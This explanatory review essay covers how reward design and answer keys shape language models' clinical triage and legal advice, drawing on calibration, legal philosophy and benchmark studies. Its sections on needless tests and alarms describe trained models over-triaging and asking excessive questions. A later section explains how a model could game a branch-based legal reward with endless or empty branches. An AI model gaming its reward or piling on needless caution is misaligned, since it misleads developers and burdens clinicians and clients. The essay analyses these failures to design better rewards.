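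Stating costs in a prompt doesn't work with every model. GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely, Claude models moved in the right direction but too little, and GPT-5-mini hardly responded without reasoning. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open models on the records of 768 patients, asking whether each patient was at high risk of diabetes. The prompts stated 11 different cost ratios in three wordings. Larger costs consistently pushed the answers in the right direction in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Yet the researchers could read a patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as ordinary statistical methods could predict it, so the models had the information about risk but didn't combine it properly with the costs.

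A hospital can avoid this problem by applying the threshold outside the model. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, decide how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm, and find the cut-off that gives the lowest weighted total of these errors on that sample. This works even if the model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, as most were in their study, provided the model ranks patients well.

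A modest sample isn't enough to check a model's probabilities for rare dangers. If a model gives 100 patients a 0.02 chance of dissection, about two of them should have one, but finding none or four would be unremarkable. It would take thousands of cases to tell whether 0.02 was accurate. Expected calibration error (ECE) wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a model that estimated 0.01 when the true risk was 0.05 would be off by only 0.04, but its estimate would still fall below the threshold for a scan.

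A model's stated confidence also doesn't reliably warn of its worst errors. *ELICITED* (2026) examined cases where models gave one of the two lowest urgency levels to patients whose records had one of the two highest. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made this mistake, but other models were not.

The best argument for keeping some costs of error in training is that the clinician can apply costs only to the information the model has gathered. In the meningitis case, only two of the tool's 20 runs included a question about neck stiffness, a classic sign. Setting a threshold later cannot make up for a missing question. Schmidgall and colleagues make the same point about software that checks a model's replies for dangerous content, which cannot detect what a reply leaves out. It therefore makes sense to use costs in training to decide which questions are worth asking,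 and to keep them out of the reported probabilities.

To encourage useful questions, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* gave extra credit during training for each answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The average reward on the diagnostic task, scored without the extra credit, was 0.313, compared with 0.285 for ordinary GRPO. Among patients at moderate risk, the share for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible result rose from 38% to 67%. However, the extra credit is based on reduced uncertainty rather than reduced harm, so a question that separates two harmless conditions may earn more than one that lowers the chance of dissection from 0.05 to 0.01.

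### Needless tests

If doctors scanned every patient like the one with chest pain, 19 of every 20 scans would find no dissection. Scanning is still worthwhile at the assumed costs, because 20 scans cost 40 and one missed dissection costs 100. But this depends on estimating the scan's cost accurately. If each scan cost 6 instead of 2, 20 scans would cost 120, and the same patient shouldn't have one.

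Training can easily produce too much caution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* also tried training the questions and the final decision separately. At its best point, the model did better on high-risk patients but asked 4.4 questions on average, and the share of low-risk patients for whom at least one attempt came close to the best result fell from 48% to 4%. Some scoring rules do not penalize over-triage. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) searches for better triage programs using a score, one part of which counts a patient placed one level too high as correct.

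The remedy is to set realistic penalties for tests and over-triage, and to allow steps with smaller penalties first. If a quick blood test lowered the chance of dissection to 0.01, the expected loss without a scan would fall to 1, and the scan would no longer be justified.

### Too many alarms

*EarlyDx* (2026) examined current models' warnings about six urgent conditions, including heart attack, stroke and pulmonary embolism. Claude named at least one of these conditions in 46 of 200 randomly chosen emergency visits, while the records listed one in only 14 of the 200. Claude found 85% of the recorded conditions and the clinician found 78%. But only 25% to 28% of the leading models' warnings matched the records, compared with 44% of the clinician's.

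A low match rate doesn't prove that the warnings were unjustified, since a justified scan for dissection finds nothing 95% of the time. The greater worry is alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings begin to ignore them. If a doctor ignored half of all dissection warnings, the net saving in the chest-pain case would fall from 3 to 1.5 per patient. She might also ignore the warning for a patient whose chance of dissection was 0.50. The counts in *EarlyDx* don't show whether alarm fatigue occurs, so we don't know how much harm it does.

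A larger penalty for each warning would reduce the number of warnings but lead to more missed cases. Showing the probability and recommended action with each warning would let the doctor distinguish a probability of 0.05 from one of 0.50 without suppressing either warning. The training reward can't settle whether busy doctors would use those numbers, so that would need to be tested in an experiment with doctors.

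### Who chooses the weights

Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public insurer can reasonably want different trade-offs. A patient who lives three hours from the nearest scanner faces a different burden from one already in the emergency department. A developer who sets the weights in a training reward imposes one choice on all of them, usually without their knowledge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* sets its reward weights by hand and says that they are not estimates of real clinical outcomes.

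A hospital that doesn't specify how to weigh different kinds of error accepts whatever trade-off its supplier's model makes between them, and that trade-off may change with the next update. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested all had some trade-off built in, and it varied with the model and even with how much reasoning the model did.

This favors weighting errors at decision time wherever a clinician or hospital is in charge, because they can state the trade-off, check its results and change it. Someone at home with chest pain can't be expected to choose those weights. For a service used directly by patients, Yamin and colleagues recommend asking about priorities or using a clearly stated default that puts safety first. With a default, the company running the service would have to decide how many needless hospital trips to allow.

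## Do legal questions have one right answer?

A medical answer key can record what a later scan showed, but law has no equivalent test. A court's ruling ends a dispute, but lawyers can still argue that it was wrong. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hard legal question has a right answer apart from the ruling, and their positions imply different things about what a model learns by matching a legal answer key.

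To set missing facts aside, suppose the tenant with the broken heater has given her address, and a local statute (invented for this example) lets tenants withhold rent while a home is "unfit to live in".

### Hart and Dworkin

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature he called open texture. A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Under the tenant's statute, a month without heat in January is a clear case, and a heater that fails for two nights in May is a doubtful one. Hart thought that existing law doesn't fix the result in doubtful cases, so the judge must use discretion to choose, much as a legislator would. He also thought that people can follow most rules most of the time without making such choices.

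Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is applying a scoring rule and can apply it wrongly. It would be a different game if the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says. An answer key copied from a court's decision is like the scorer's ruling. In a clear case, we can check the key against the legal rule. In a doubtful case, on Hart's view, we can check only whether the court's choice was reasonable.

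Ronald Dworkin rejected this account of hard cases. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), he discussed a New York case in which a man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The man seemed entitled to the money under the statute on wills, but the court refused because nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin took this as evidence that law includes principles as well as rules, and that principles still bind judges when no rule settles a case. In *Hard Cases* (1975), he imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman ability who finds the principles that best fit and justify past decisions as a whole. For Dworkin, the right answer is the one that follows from those principles. He accepted that no procedure can prove which answer that is, and that able lawyers will disagree about it. He thought true ties would be rare in a developed legal system.

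If two judges disagree about the heater in May, Hart would say that both may have ruled within the law, while Dworkin would say that at least one has probably made a mistake, even if nobody can prove which.

### Realists, critical scholars and easy cases

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s doubted that rules explain court decisions as fully as judges' opinions suggest. They built on Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had defined law in 1897 as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". In 1950, the realist Karl Llewellyn listed pairs of opposing principles that courts used to interpret statutes. Under one pair, courts read a statute narrowly if it departs from older judge-made law, but broadly if it provides a remedy for a wrong. The tenant's statute does both, so a judge could cite an accepted principle for either result.

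Arbel and Hoffman (2026) note in *Generative Gap Filling* that Llewellyn expected judges to converge because they recognize the same recurring types of situation. A model could therefore learn to predict courts well even if the written rules left many results open.

Critical legal scholars made a stronger claim in the 1970s and 1980s. In its boldest form, it holds that a skilled lawyer can use accepted legal arguments to justify either result in almost any case. On this view, lawyers agree on many answers because they share conventions and political assumptions, not because the legal materials require those answers.

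Ken Kress replied in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989), as others have, that easy cases are everywhere. A tenant whose home has no defects owes her rent, and hardly anyone would go to court over it. Law reports make law look less settled than it is because predictable disputes tend to end before trial. The reply is convincing against the boldest claim, at least for anyone who wants to know what a tenant should do. It's weaker against the realists, who took most of their examples from appeals, and a critical scholar can still say that convention makes the easy cases easy.

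### What the key stands for

Each view gives a different meaning to the keyed answer "yes, she may withhold the rent":

| View | No heat for a month in January | No heat for two nights in May |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | The law | One court's choice |
| Dworkin | The law | The law, if the court got it right |
| Realists | A safe prediction of what a court will do | A less certain prediction |
| Critical scholars, in the boldest form | A convention that lawyers share | A political choice |

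In the January case, a developer can use the same answer key whichever view is correct. Bar exam questions with one keyed answer are mostly of this kind, if they are well written. In the May case, the developer has to decide what the model should learn.

Some researchers explicitly frame the task as prediction. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has models predict how a particular US Supreme Court justice answered a yes-or-no legal question, given a profile of that justice's legal philosophy. The answer key for the same question can therefore be yes for one justice and no for another without contradiction.

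The choice of what the key records also changes which confidence is well-calibrated. Suppose that 60% of the judges in the tenant's area would rule for her in the May case, and that judges vote independently. If the key records the decision of one randomly chosen judge, a model should answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.60. If it records the majority decision of three judges, the right confidence is 0.65, and with seven judges it is 0.71, even though the law and the judges' opinions are the same in each case.

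### Five hundred split appeals

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models answer hard legal questions consistently in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 turn each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told o1 to change the names, make both arguments equally strong and hide which side won. They then asked each of three models 20 times per case which party should win, with settings chosen to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

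| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Answers that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also put 50 of the questions to o1 itself, which gave conflicting answers to 14, although its settings allowed more random variation.

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. Some later papers cite the study as a 2026 publication, which is the date of the conference proceedings, not of a new experiment. The percentages also depend on the number of attempts. A model that gives its less common answer 5% of the time has a 64% chance of contradicting itself within 20 attempts. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, the chance is 18%.

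A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. In one case, the result depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. Hart could cite this as an example of open texture. Dworkin could reply that a competent analysis can still give a principle the wrong weight, so the expert's finding doesn't show which of them is right.

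Instability was a poor way to find hard questions. If it reflected something about the questions, the three models should have been unstable on mostly the same ones. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with 11.5 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times to almost 90% of the questions, although all of these had divided a panel of judges.

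Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that two of the models did slightly better than chance at matching the court and one did worse. They give margins of error of about one percentage point, which would be right if each model's 10,000 answers were independent. But each model answered the same 500 questions 20 times, and most repetitions gave the same result. With 500 independent questions, the margin would be about four points, and none of the three models would clearly differ from chance. A low score is also expected when the summaries present both sides as equally strong.

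*Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that these questions require a judgment on all the issues in a case, and that nothing suggests the cases depended mainly on the meaning of words. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about open texture, which concerns how a particular word or rule applies.

### Newer models and better advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested newer models on 15 split court decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups (models with different reasoning settings) decided who should win after reading one argument from each side.

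Every judge's decisions depended partly on which advocate argued each side. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, beat GPT-4o, the weakest, between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Each advocate argued both sides of the cases, so the merits can't explain the gap. Some sensitivity to argument is desirable, as Suttle and Lillis say, because a judge who can't be persuaded isn't giving the parties a hearing. They don't claim to know how much sensitivity is too much.

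The effect of argument order is easier to assess because the order has no legal significance. Reversing it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it saw only the facts and the legal issue, but changed its answer in 18% of trials when the researchers reversed the order. Some of that 18% may be ordinary variation, since the researchers don't report how often a model changed its answer when it saw the same arguments again in the same order. Still, the result suggests that asking a model the same question many times can make its answer look firmer than it is.

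The large commercial models nevertheless had a statistically significant preference for one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, across many different pairs of arguments. The party they preferred had won in court in only 36% to 55% of those cases. This shows that a model can consistently favor one side of a question that divided senior judges, and that the court may have ruled for the other side. There are too few cases to show that the models did worse than chance.

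### Why a dissent is an imperfect sign

Both studies use a dissent as a sign that a question is hard. Suttle and Lillis reason that appellate judges are competent and are trying to find the best answer, so if they disagree about a question, experts can disagree about it. This is a sensible way to collect hard questions. But a dissent doesn't show that the law leaves a question open, because on Dworkin's view judges can disagree about a question that has a right answer.

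Judges also split for reasons other than unclear law. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They counted each article of the human rights convention that an applicant relied on as a separate question, and the judges split on about 7% of these. The possible causes they list include ambiguous law, complicated facts, the political setting of a case, and judges' different legal traditions and values. Judges disagreed slightly more when the country being sued ranked high for democracy. They disagreed slightly less in the court's officially designated "key cases", which the researchers had expected to be the most contested. (The paper also reports significantly more disagreement over vulnerable applicants, but its test statistic of 1.89 would normally mean a p-value of about 0.06, not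 the 0.006 it gives.)

In about 60% of the split votes in the court's seven-judge chambers, only one judge dissented. Some of these lone dissents may be mistakes or personal convictions. If each judge independently departed from settled law in 1% of votes, the chamber would still split about 7% of the time. Nearly all of those splits would be six to one, so such rare, independent departures can't explain the other 40% of split votes, in which at least two judges dissented.

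A unanimous vote can be just as misleading. Suppose one in five judges would rule against the tenant in the May case. Three judges drawn at random would still all agree 52% of the time, and the case would then not appear in a collection of split decisions. Judges may also keep quiet about a disagreement to save time or present a united court.

Vote shares contain more information than whether any judge dissented, but a model may not learn much from them. Xu and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a small, older language model, to predict the court's decisions. It did worse on split votes than on unanimous ones (53.7 against 69.3 on a standard accuracy score out of 100). Among the split votes, though, the difficulty of a case for the model was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had divided. Training the model on vote shares instead of outcomes brought its probabilities only slightly closer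 to the judges' votes. The test set had only 112 split votes, and newer models might do better.

### Why agreement among models is weaker evidence still

Arbel and Hoffman found a task on which legal readers disagree but models mostly agree. They hid a clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. Ordinary readers chose correctly 55% of the time, lawyers and judges 59%, and six leading models 88%. They also report that the models' answers varied less than people's. This is partly because the models were more accurate, and readers who choose correctly all choose the same outcome.

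Their answer key represents what the parties actually wrote, which none of the philosophers' views describes. They chose it because critics had objected that legal meaning has no accessible "ground truth" for grading a model. Even so, the key needed some interpretation. In one dispute, a manufacturer made extra bottles after a customer's forecast and stored them for several months. The hidden clause allowed it to charge for stock held because of a forecast, and also mentioned stock held for more than three months. The researchers marked the answer that relied on the forecast as correct. They admit that the answer relying on the storage time is "tempting" and that the clause is awkwardly written.

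The same dispute shows that agreement can be weak evidence of a correct answer. A follow-up question was what price the manufacturer could charge. None of the 84 model runs that had answered the first question correctly got this one right, while people did much better. Of those 84 runs, 81 chose the same wrong answer, apparently because they relied on a price list elsewhere in the contract.

A larger test with 119 recent contracts also found shared errors. The models were right 87% of the time on average, and all six were right on 87 contracts, but all six were wrong on the same five. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every contract, all six would almost certainly never have been wrong on the same one. Some contracts are harder than others for any reader, which explains part of the overlap. The hidden clauses in those five contracts may also have contributed, since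 a check done with a model's help suggests that each reversed the usual commercial or legal rule. One, for example, let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without asking. Overall, the models were right 94% of the time when the clause followed the usual rule and 60% when it didn't. Models that have learned the same conventions will agree when they rely on them, even where the conventions don't apply.

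There was a right answer in these contracts, but the problem is more serious where experts have two defensible readings. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the official marking rules were clear, examiners and models gave similar marks. But the rules don't specify how to mark an essay that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the statute. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

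Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two more lenient examiners, and none consistently marked as the strict one did. Three leading models agreed with one another more than the examiners did across the 15 essays, scoring 0.77 against 0.36 on a standard measure where 1 means perfect agreement. Someone who saw only the models' marks would conclude that the marking rules had settled how to mark the essays. The result is only an illustration, because the examiners' disagreement involved just three essays and one strict examiner, and concerned how to mark an answer rather than what the law is. But it shows that models can agree with one another because their answers fall on the same side of a dispute between experts.

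Agreement among models is therefore a risky way to decide which legal questions should have a single answer key. In the split appeals, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed 79% of the time, although each matched the court only slightly more than half the time. If their agreement had come only from tracking the court's decisions, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. The additional agreement came from something else they shared, perhaps similar training or a slant in the summaries. A developer who kept only the questions on which both models agreed would have kept most of the 500, even though the judges had split on every one.

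## Rewarding legal answers that depend on facts and jurisdiction

The tenant has to say where she lives before anyone can argue about what "unfit to live in" means. If she doesn't, a good model either asks her or gives the result for each jurisdiction. The main legal models trained with reinforcement learning get little or no reward for such replies. The alternatives below are proposals and tests, and no one has yet used them to train a model that answers clients.

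### What current legal rewards credit

The reward that Cai and colleagues used for Unilaw-R1 gives at most 0.3 to a reply of "it depends" with no letter, for its format and reasoning. A correctly formatted blind guess among four options earns 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.325 on average, even if its reasoning scores nothing. Only the reasoning score could credit a conditional answer. It is based on whether the reply gives a legal rule, the facts and a conclusion that follows from both, and a conditional answer does this for each set of facts. But such an answer would score well only if the standard answer were conditional too.

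*Legal∆* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the model's reasoning raises its confidence in the answer. The paper measures confidence by the average logit of the answer's tokens (a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities). A correct answer receives half the full reward if the reasoning leaves this average unchanged, 73% if it raises the average by 5, and 27% if it lowers the average by 5.

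If the answer key in the rent case is "yes", reasoning that mentions places where withholding rent leads to eviction will probably lower the model's confidence in "yes", which lowers the reward. The same multiplier could favor a conditional answer, but only if the correctness part of the reward accepted one. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, removing the multiplier lowered the average score on five legal tasks from 73.5 to 70.5, mostly because sentencing predictions got worse. Dai and colleagues treat rising logits as a sign of better reasoning, but they don't report whether the added confidence matched the model's accuracy.

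*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases in four steps: the facts, the applicable articles of law, the charge and the sentence. Three quarters of the reward is for correct formatting and matching the court's decision. The rest is for including all four steps and keeping them consistent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the score for charges from 0.871 under imitation training alone to 0.928, and the score for sentences from 0.422 to 0.551.

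For charges, the reward is the share of named charges that are correct multiplied by the share of correct charges that the model named. This works well when a defendant is guilty of two crimes, but it discourages a conditional answer. If the facts leave a 0.6 chance of theft and a 0.4 chance of robbery, naming theft alone earns 0.6 on average, while naming both earns 0.5 because half the list is always wrong. The rank-sensitive reward for lists of diagnoses had the same weakness.

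One part of the JPO reward could credit a conditional answer, but it makes up only about 6% of the total. It checks that the charges fit the cited articles by pairing each article with the named charge that fits it best. An answer that gave theft under one article if the owner was absent, and robbery under another if someone threatened her, would get full marks on this check.

All three systems learn from Chinese exam questions or from the facts in Chinese court records, so the country never varies. The questions also normally include the facts needed to answer them. Teaching these models to ask for missing facts would therefore require both a different reward and training questions that leave some facts out.

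### Which country's law a chatbot assumes

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models from American and Chinese developers 60 short topics that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". They wrote each topic in English and Chinese, used three sets of instructions, and recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 replies relied on. The table pools the seven models for two of the three sets of instructions. Most of its figures are estimates from separate averages for the American and Chinese models.

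| Language and instruction | US | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| English, "Give only one answer" | 74.5% | 1% | 16% | under 1% | 8% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1% | 51% | under 1% | 12% | 36% |
| Chinese, "Give only one answer" | 2% | 53.3% | 1% | under 1% | 43% |

Telling the models to give one answer tripled the share of English replies based on US law, and comparisons between countries almost disappeared. In Chinese, about half of the replies were already based on Chinese law, and the instruction barely changed that. One would expect a single-answer reward to have the effect seen in English, but that effect came from a prompt, so it doesn't show that training with such a reward would do the same.

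A wrong assumption about the country can make a fluent answer useless. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants who had to correct AI-generated tax advice that applied US rules to Canadians. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the user's location or state at the start which country an answer covers. Their categories don't separate replies that asked where the user lived, so we can't tell how often the models already asked. For the tenant, even "US law" would be too broad, because housing statutes differ between states.

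### Facts collected and questions not asked

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for the facts they need. It had 26 models interview simulated clients about 461 disputes taken from Chinese and US court opinions. The clients described events as they believed them to be, which often differed from what the court found. Each model had up to ten turns before writing a legal memo.

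GLM-5.1 covered 0.766 of the facts that experts had listed, but scored only 0.360 on asking the follow-up questions the experts considered necessary. (The paper describes fact coverage in one place as facts collected and in another as facts mentioned in the memo.) A model can score well on the first measure and badly on the second because clients volunteer many facts, but not a document nobody has asked to see or the weak point in their own story.

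All 26 models scored lower on questions than on facts, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured the two. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-5.2 covered about as many facts as GLM-5.1 (0.787) but scored higher on questions (0.563). Its memos also dealt with more of the legal points on the experts' list (0.467 compared with 0.331). Better questions may have led to better memos, or GPT-5.2 may be better at both. Models generally did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk, although those clients most need someone to ask the right questions.

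### Checking each branch of the rent case

A reward could credit a conditional answer by checking its result for each jurisdiction separately. In an invented example with five jurisdictions, a tenant may withhold rent for a broken heater in A, B and C but not in D or E. If the answer key follows the law of one jurisdiction chosen at random, a bare "yes" is right 60% of the time.

A checker scores a conditional answer by filling in each jurisdiction and reading off the result. "Yes in A, B and C; no in D and E" gives the right result for all five. In the table, the branch score is the average over the five jurisdictions, counting 1 for a right result, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The last column shows this score minus 0.05 for each branch in the answer.

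| Reply | Single-answer reward | Branch score | Minus 0.05 per branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "It depends on where you live" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes in A and B; no in D; I don't know about C and E" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "Yes in A, B and C; no in D and E" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The same results in five separate branches | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The same results in 100 branches | 0 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

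Without the penalty for wrong results, the bare "yes" would score 0.60, the same as the third reply, which contains no mistakes and states the model's uncertainty. As with abstention, the size of the penalty sets the confidence level above which the model should answer, here 50% for each jurisdiction.

Unilaw-R1, Legal∆ and JPO do not score answers this way. A developer who wanted to try it would need an answer key for each jurisdiction. These keys are easiest to write for yes-or-no questions about statutes.

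Asking the tenant for the missing facts is often simpler than listing every possibility. Suppose the result also depends on whether the tenant gave written notice and whether the landlord has had time to fix the heater. Five jurisdictions and two yes-or-no facts produce up to 20 combinations, but three questions would identify the one that applies. When training on whole conversations, a developer could score the answer the model gives after the tenant replies and subtract a little for each question.

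### How a model could exploit the branches

If the reward doesn't penalize extra branches, nothing discourages a model from adding more. It could distinguish between months, types of heater and ages of building until the answer had hundreds of branches. If they were all correct, the reply would get full marks, even though no tenant would read it.

A penalty for each branch discourages this and leads the model to group places with the same result. But it can also lead the model to omit exceptions that matter. Suppose a special rule reverses the result for 1% of tenants. Adding a branch for them would change their score from −1 to 1, which would raise the average by only 0.02. With a penalty of 0.05 per branch, the model would score higher by leaving the exception out, even if those tenants could lose their homes. As with aortic dissection, the developer would have to give more weight to the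 cases where a mistake does the most harm.

A model could also write a branch with no legal content, such as "You may withhold rent if the law where you live allows it," which is true in all five jurisdictions. A checker who knows the law in A might read this as "yes" and mark it right. To prevent this, the checker should see only the tenant's address and the model's answer, and work out the result from them. The empty branch then gives no result and scores 0. The checker should also mark an answer wrong if two of its branches give the same tenant opposite results.

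### When the missing piece is a legal source

Many legal AI systems search for relevant passages and then have a model answer from them. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the search misses the passage that supports the answer. They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and prepared six sets of passages for each question, three with the supporting passage and three without it. Four models answered from each set, and another model labelled the answers.

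The result was LegalRewardBench, which contains 1,220 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. When the supporting passage is missing, abstaining is preferred to any attempt to answer. Franzone and colleagues used the pairs to train reward models, which score other models' answers. Their best version of Ministral-8B, which was also trained on general-purpose pairs, chose the preferred answer in 84.9% of test pairs, up from 59.3% before training. The test had only 156 pairs, so the margin of error is about six points.

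Most of the gain came from correcting for length. Abstentions are usually shorter than answers, so a reward model can learn to score by length instead of by whether the passages support the answer. When the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the length of good answers, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 84.9%.

Some of the improvement carried over to US law. On yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time, so it got all of the questions right where the correct answer was "yes" but only 0.3% of those where it was "no". After training, it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. Its 4.3-point gain on bar exam questions was within the margin of error, and two Qwen models gained at most 2.6 points on either test. Franzone and colleagues suggest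 that abstention also partly transfers, but these US tests can't measure this because all their questions have answers.

LegalRewardBench would give only limited help with conditional answers. When the supporting passage is missing, a bare refusal ties with a refusal that explains what is missing, and the researchers discarded ties. When the passage is present, one criterion is whether the answer includes the essential conditions and exceptions. This could favor a conditional answer, but it counts only if two answers tie on everything else. A missing passage also differs from a missing fact, because legal research can't supply facts such as the tenant's address.

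Models have difficulty detecting when their legal sources are incomplete. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gave models real questions from Korean legal consultations, along with some legal provisions, and tested whether they could identify which further provision they needed, if any. GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, was right 97% of the time when it already had every provision it needed, 76% when it had none of them, and 65% when it had only some.

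### Law written as a program

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose rewarding a language model for translating statutes into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. A separate program would check the translation, so the reward wouldn't depend on a stored answer to each client's question. The model would get full credit if the translation is well formed and passes tests based on legal commentary and worked examples, partial credit if it is well formed but fails some tests, and no credit otherwise.

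Catala suits conditional answers because it represents a law as a general rule with exceptions. In the rent case, the general rule might be that rent is due, with an exception if the home is unfit, the tenant gave notice and the landlord had time to make repairs. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies, it uses the general rule, or reports a gap if that rule doesn't apply either. With a correct program for each jurisdiction, a developer could calculate the answer key for every branch of a conditional answer.

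The approach is most convincing for rules that require little judgment. Heydari and Leowald give German deadlines as one example. A one-month period that starts from an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day is a weekend or holiday.

They have not run any experiments. They argue that a model can't game the reward, because it earns nothing for work the checker doesn't certify. But they accept that a translation may state the wrong rule, in which case the checker would confirm a wrong conclusion. If the tests miss the mistake, the model still gets full marks. And because the reward is for translating statutes, it wouldn't teach a model to interview a tenant.

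### The legal warrant standard

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose judging legal answers by their "warrant". An important claim has warrant if it rests on a legal source that exists, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is current, has the legal force the answer gives it, and supports the claim.

One of their test questions closely resembles the rent case. A user whose landlord won't repair the heat asks how many days they have to file a claim, but doesn't say where the home is. "Generally 30 days" fails, and so does "I cannot give legal advice." The passing reply says the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum, offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks for the location and the date of notice.

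Annotators would decide which of six actions the ideal reply takes: answer, narrow the claim, ask, warn, abstain or correct a false premise. A reply's F1 score is lower if it omits any of the ideal actions or adds others. Suppose the ideal reply would narrow, ask and warn. A reply that only asks scores 0.5, while one that does all six scores 0.67, so a model trained on this score alone might learn to do a little of everything. Taranukhin and Shwartz add safeguards. For example, a reply gets 0 if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law, and limited credit if it refuses everything when a narrower answer was possible.

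They also suggest pairing each question with a near copy that changes the jurisdiction, the date or another fact. This is similar to checking branches, but the model answers each version separately.

The standard is a proposal for testing models, and so far its creators have applied it only to 18 replies they wrote themselves. Using it as a training reward would take a lot of labelling time. Its creators estimate that a first round of labels takes at least ten minutes per prompt. If each answer took that long, labelling eight attempts at each of 250 prompts would take about 330 hours. A language model could do the labelling, but Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated judges share the weaknesses of the models they judge.

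### Missing facts and contested law

Suppose courts in jurisdiction C have split over whether a broken heater excuses the rent. Knowing that the tenant lives in C no longer settles her question. She needs to know that the courts disagree, whether or not the question has a hidden right answer, so the answer key for C could be "unsettled". A model might then call the law unsettled everywhere, but if that counts as wrong in the other four jurisdictions, its average score is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6.

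| Reward or standard | Missing facts | Contested law |
|---|---|---|
| Unilaw-R1, Legal∆, JPO | No credit for asking | The exam key or the court's decision counts as right |
| LegalRewardBench | Credits abstention when a legal source is missing | No separate category |
| Formally verified law | The program specifies which facts it needs | Detects conflicting rules but leaves judgments to people |
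| Legal warrant | Credits asking and narrowing | Credits saying that the law is unsettled |
| Branch-by-branch scoring | Credits the right result for each set of facts | Works only if the key can say "unsettled" |

Formal verification covers only some contested legal questions. It can detect when two exceptions conflict, but the dispute over a heater that fails for two nights in May is about whether one exception applies. Heydari and Leowald illustrate this limit with a five-factor test from US constitutional law. A language model judges each factor, and the checker only ensures that the model considers all five in a consistent order. The checker could therefore accept either conclusion about the heater.

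The legal warrant standard covers both problems most fully, but someone still has to decide when a question is unsettled, and lawyers may disagree about that too. Taranukhin and Shwartz want benchmarks to preserve such disagreement instead of forcing annotators to agree, but a training reward would have to turn the disagreement into a number.
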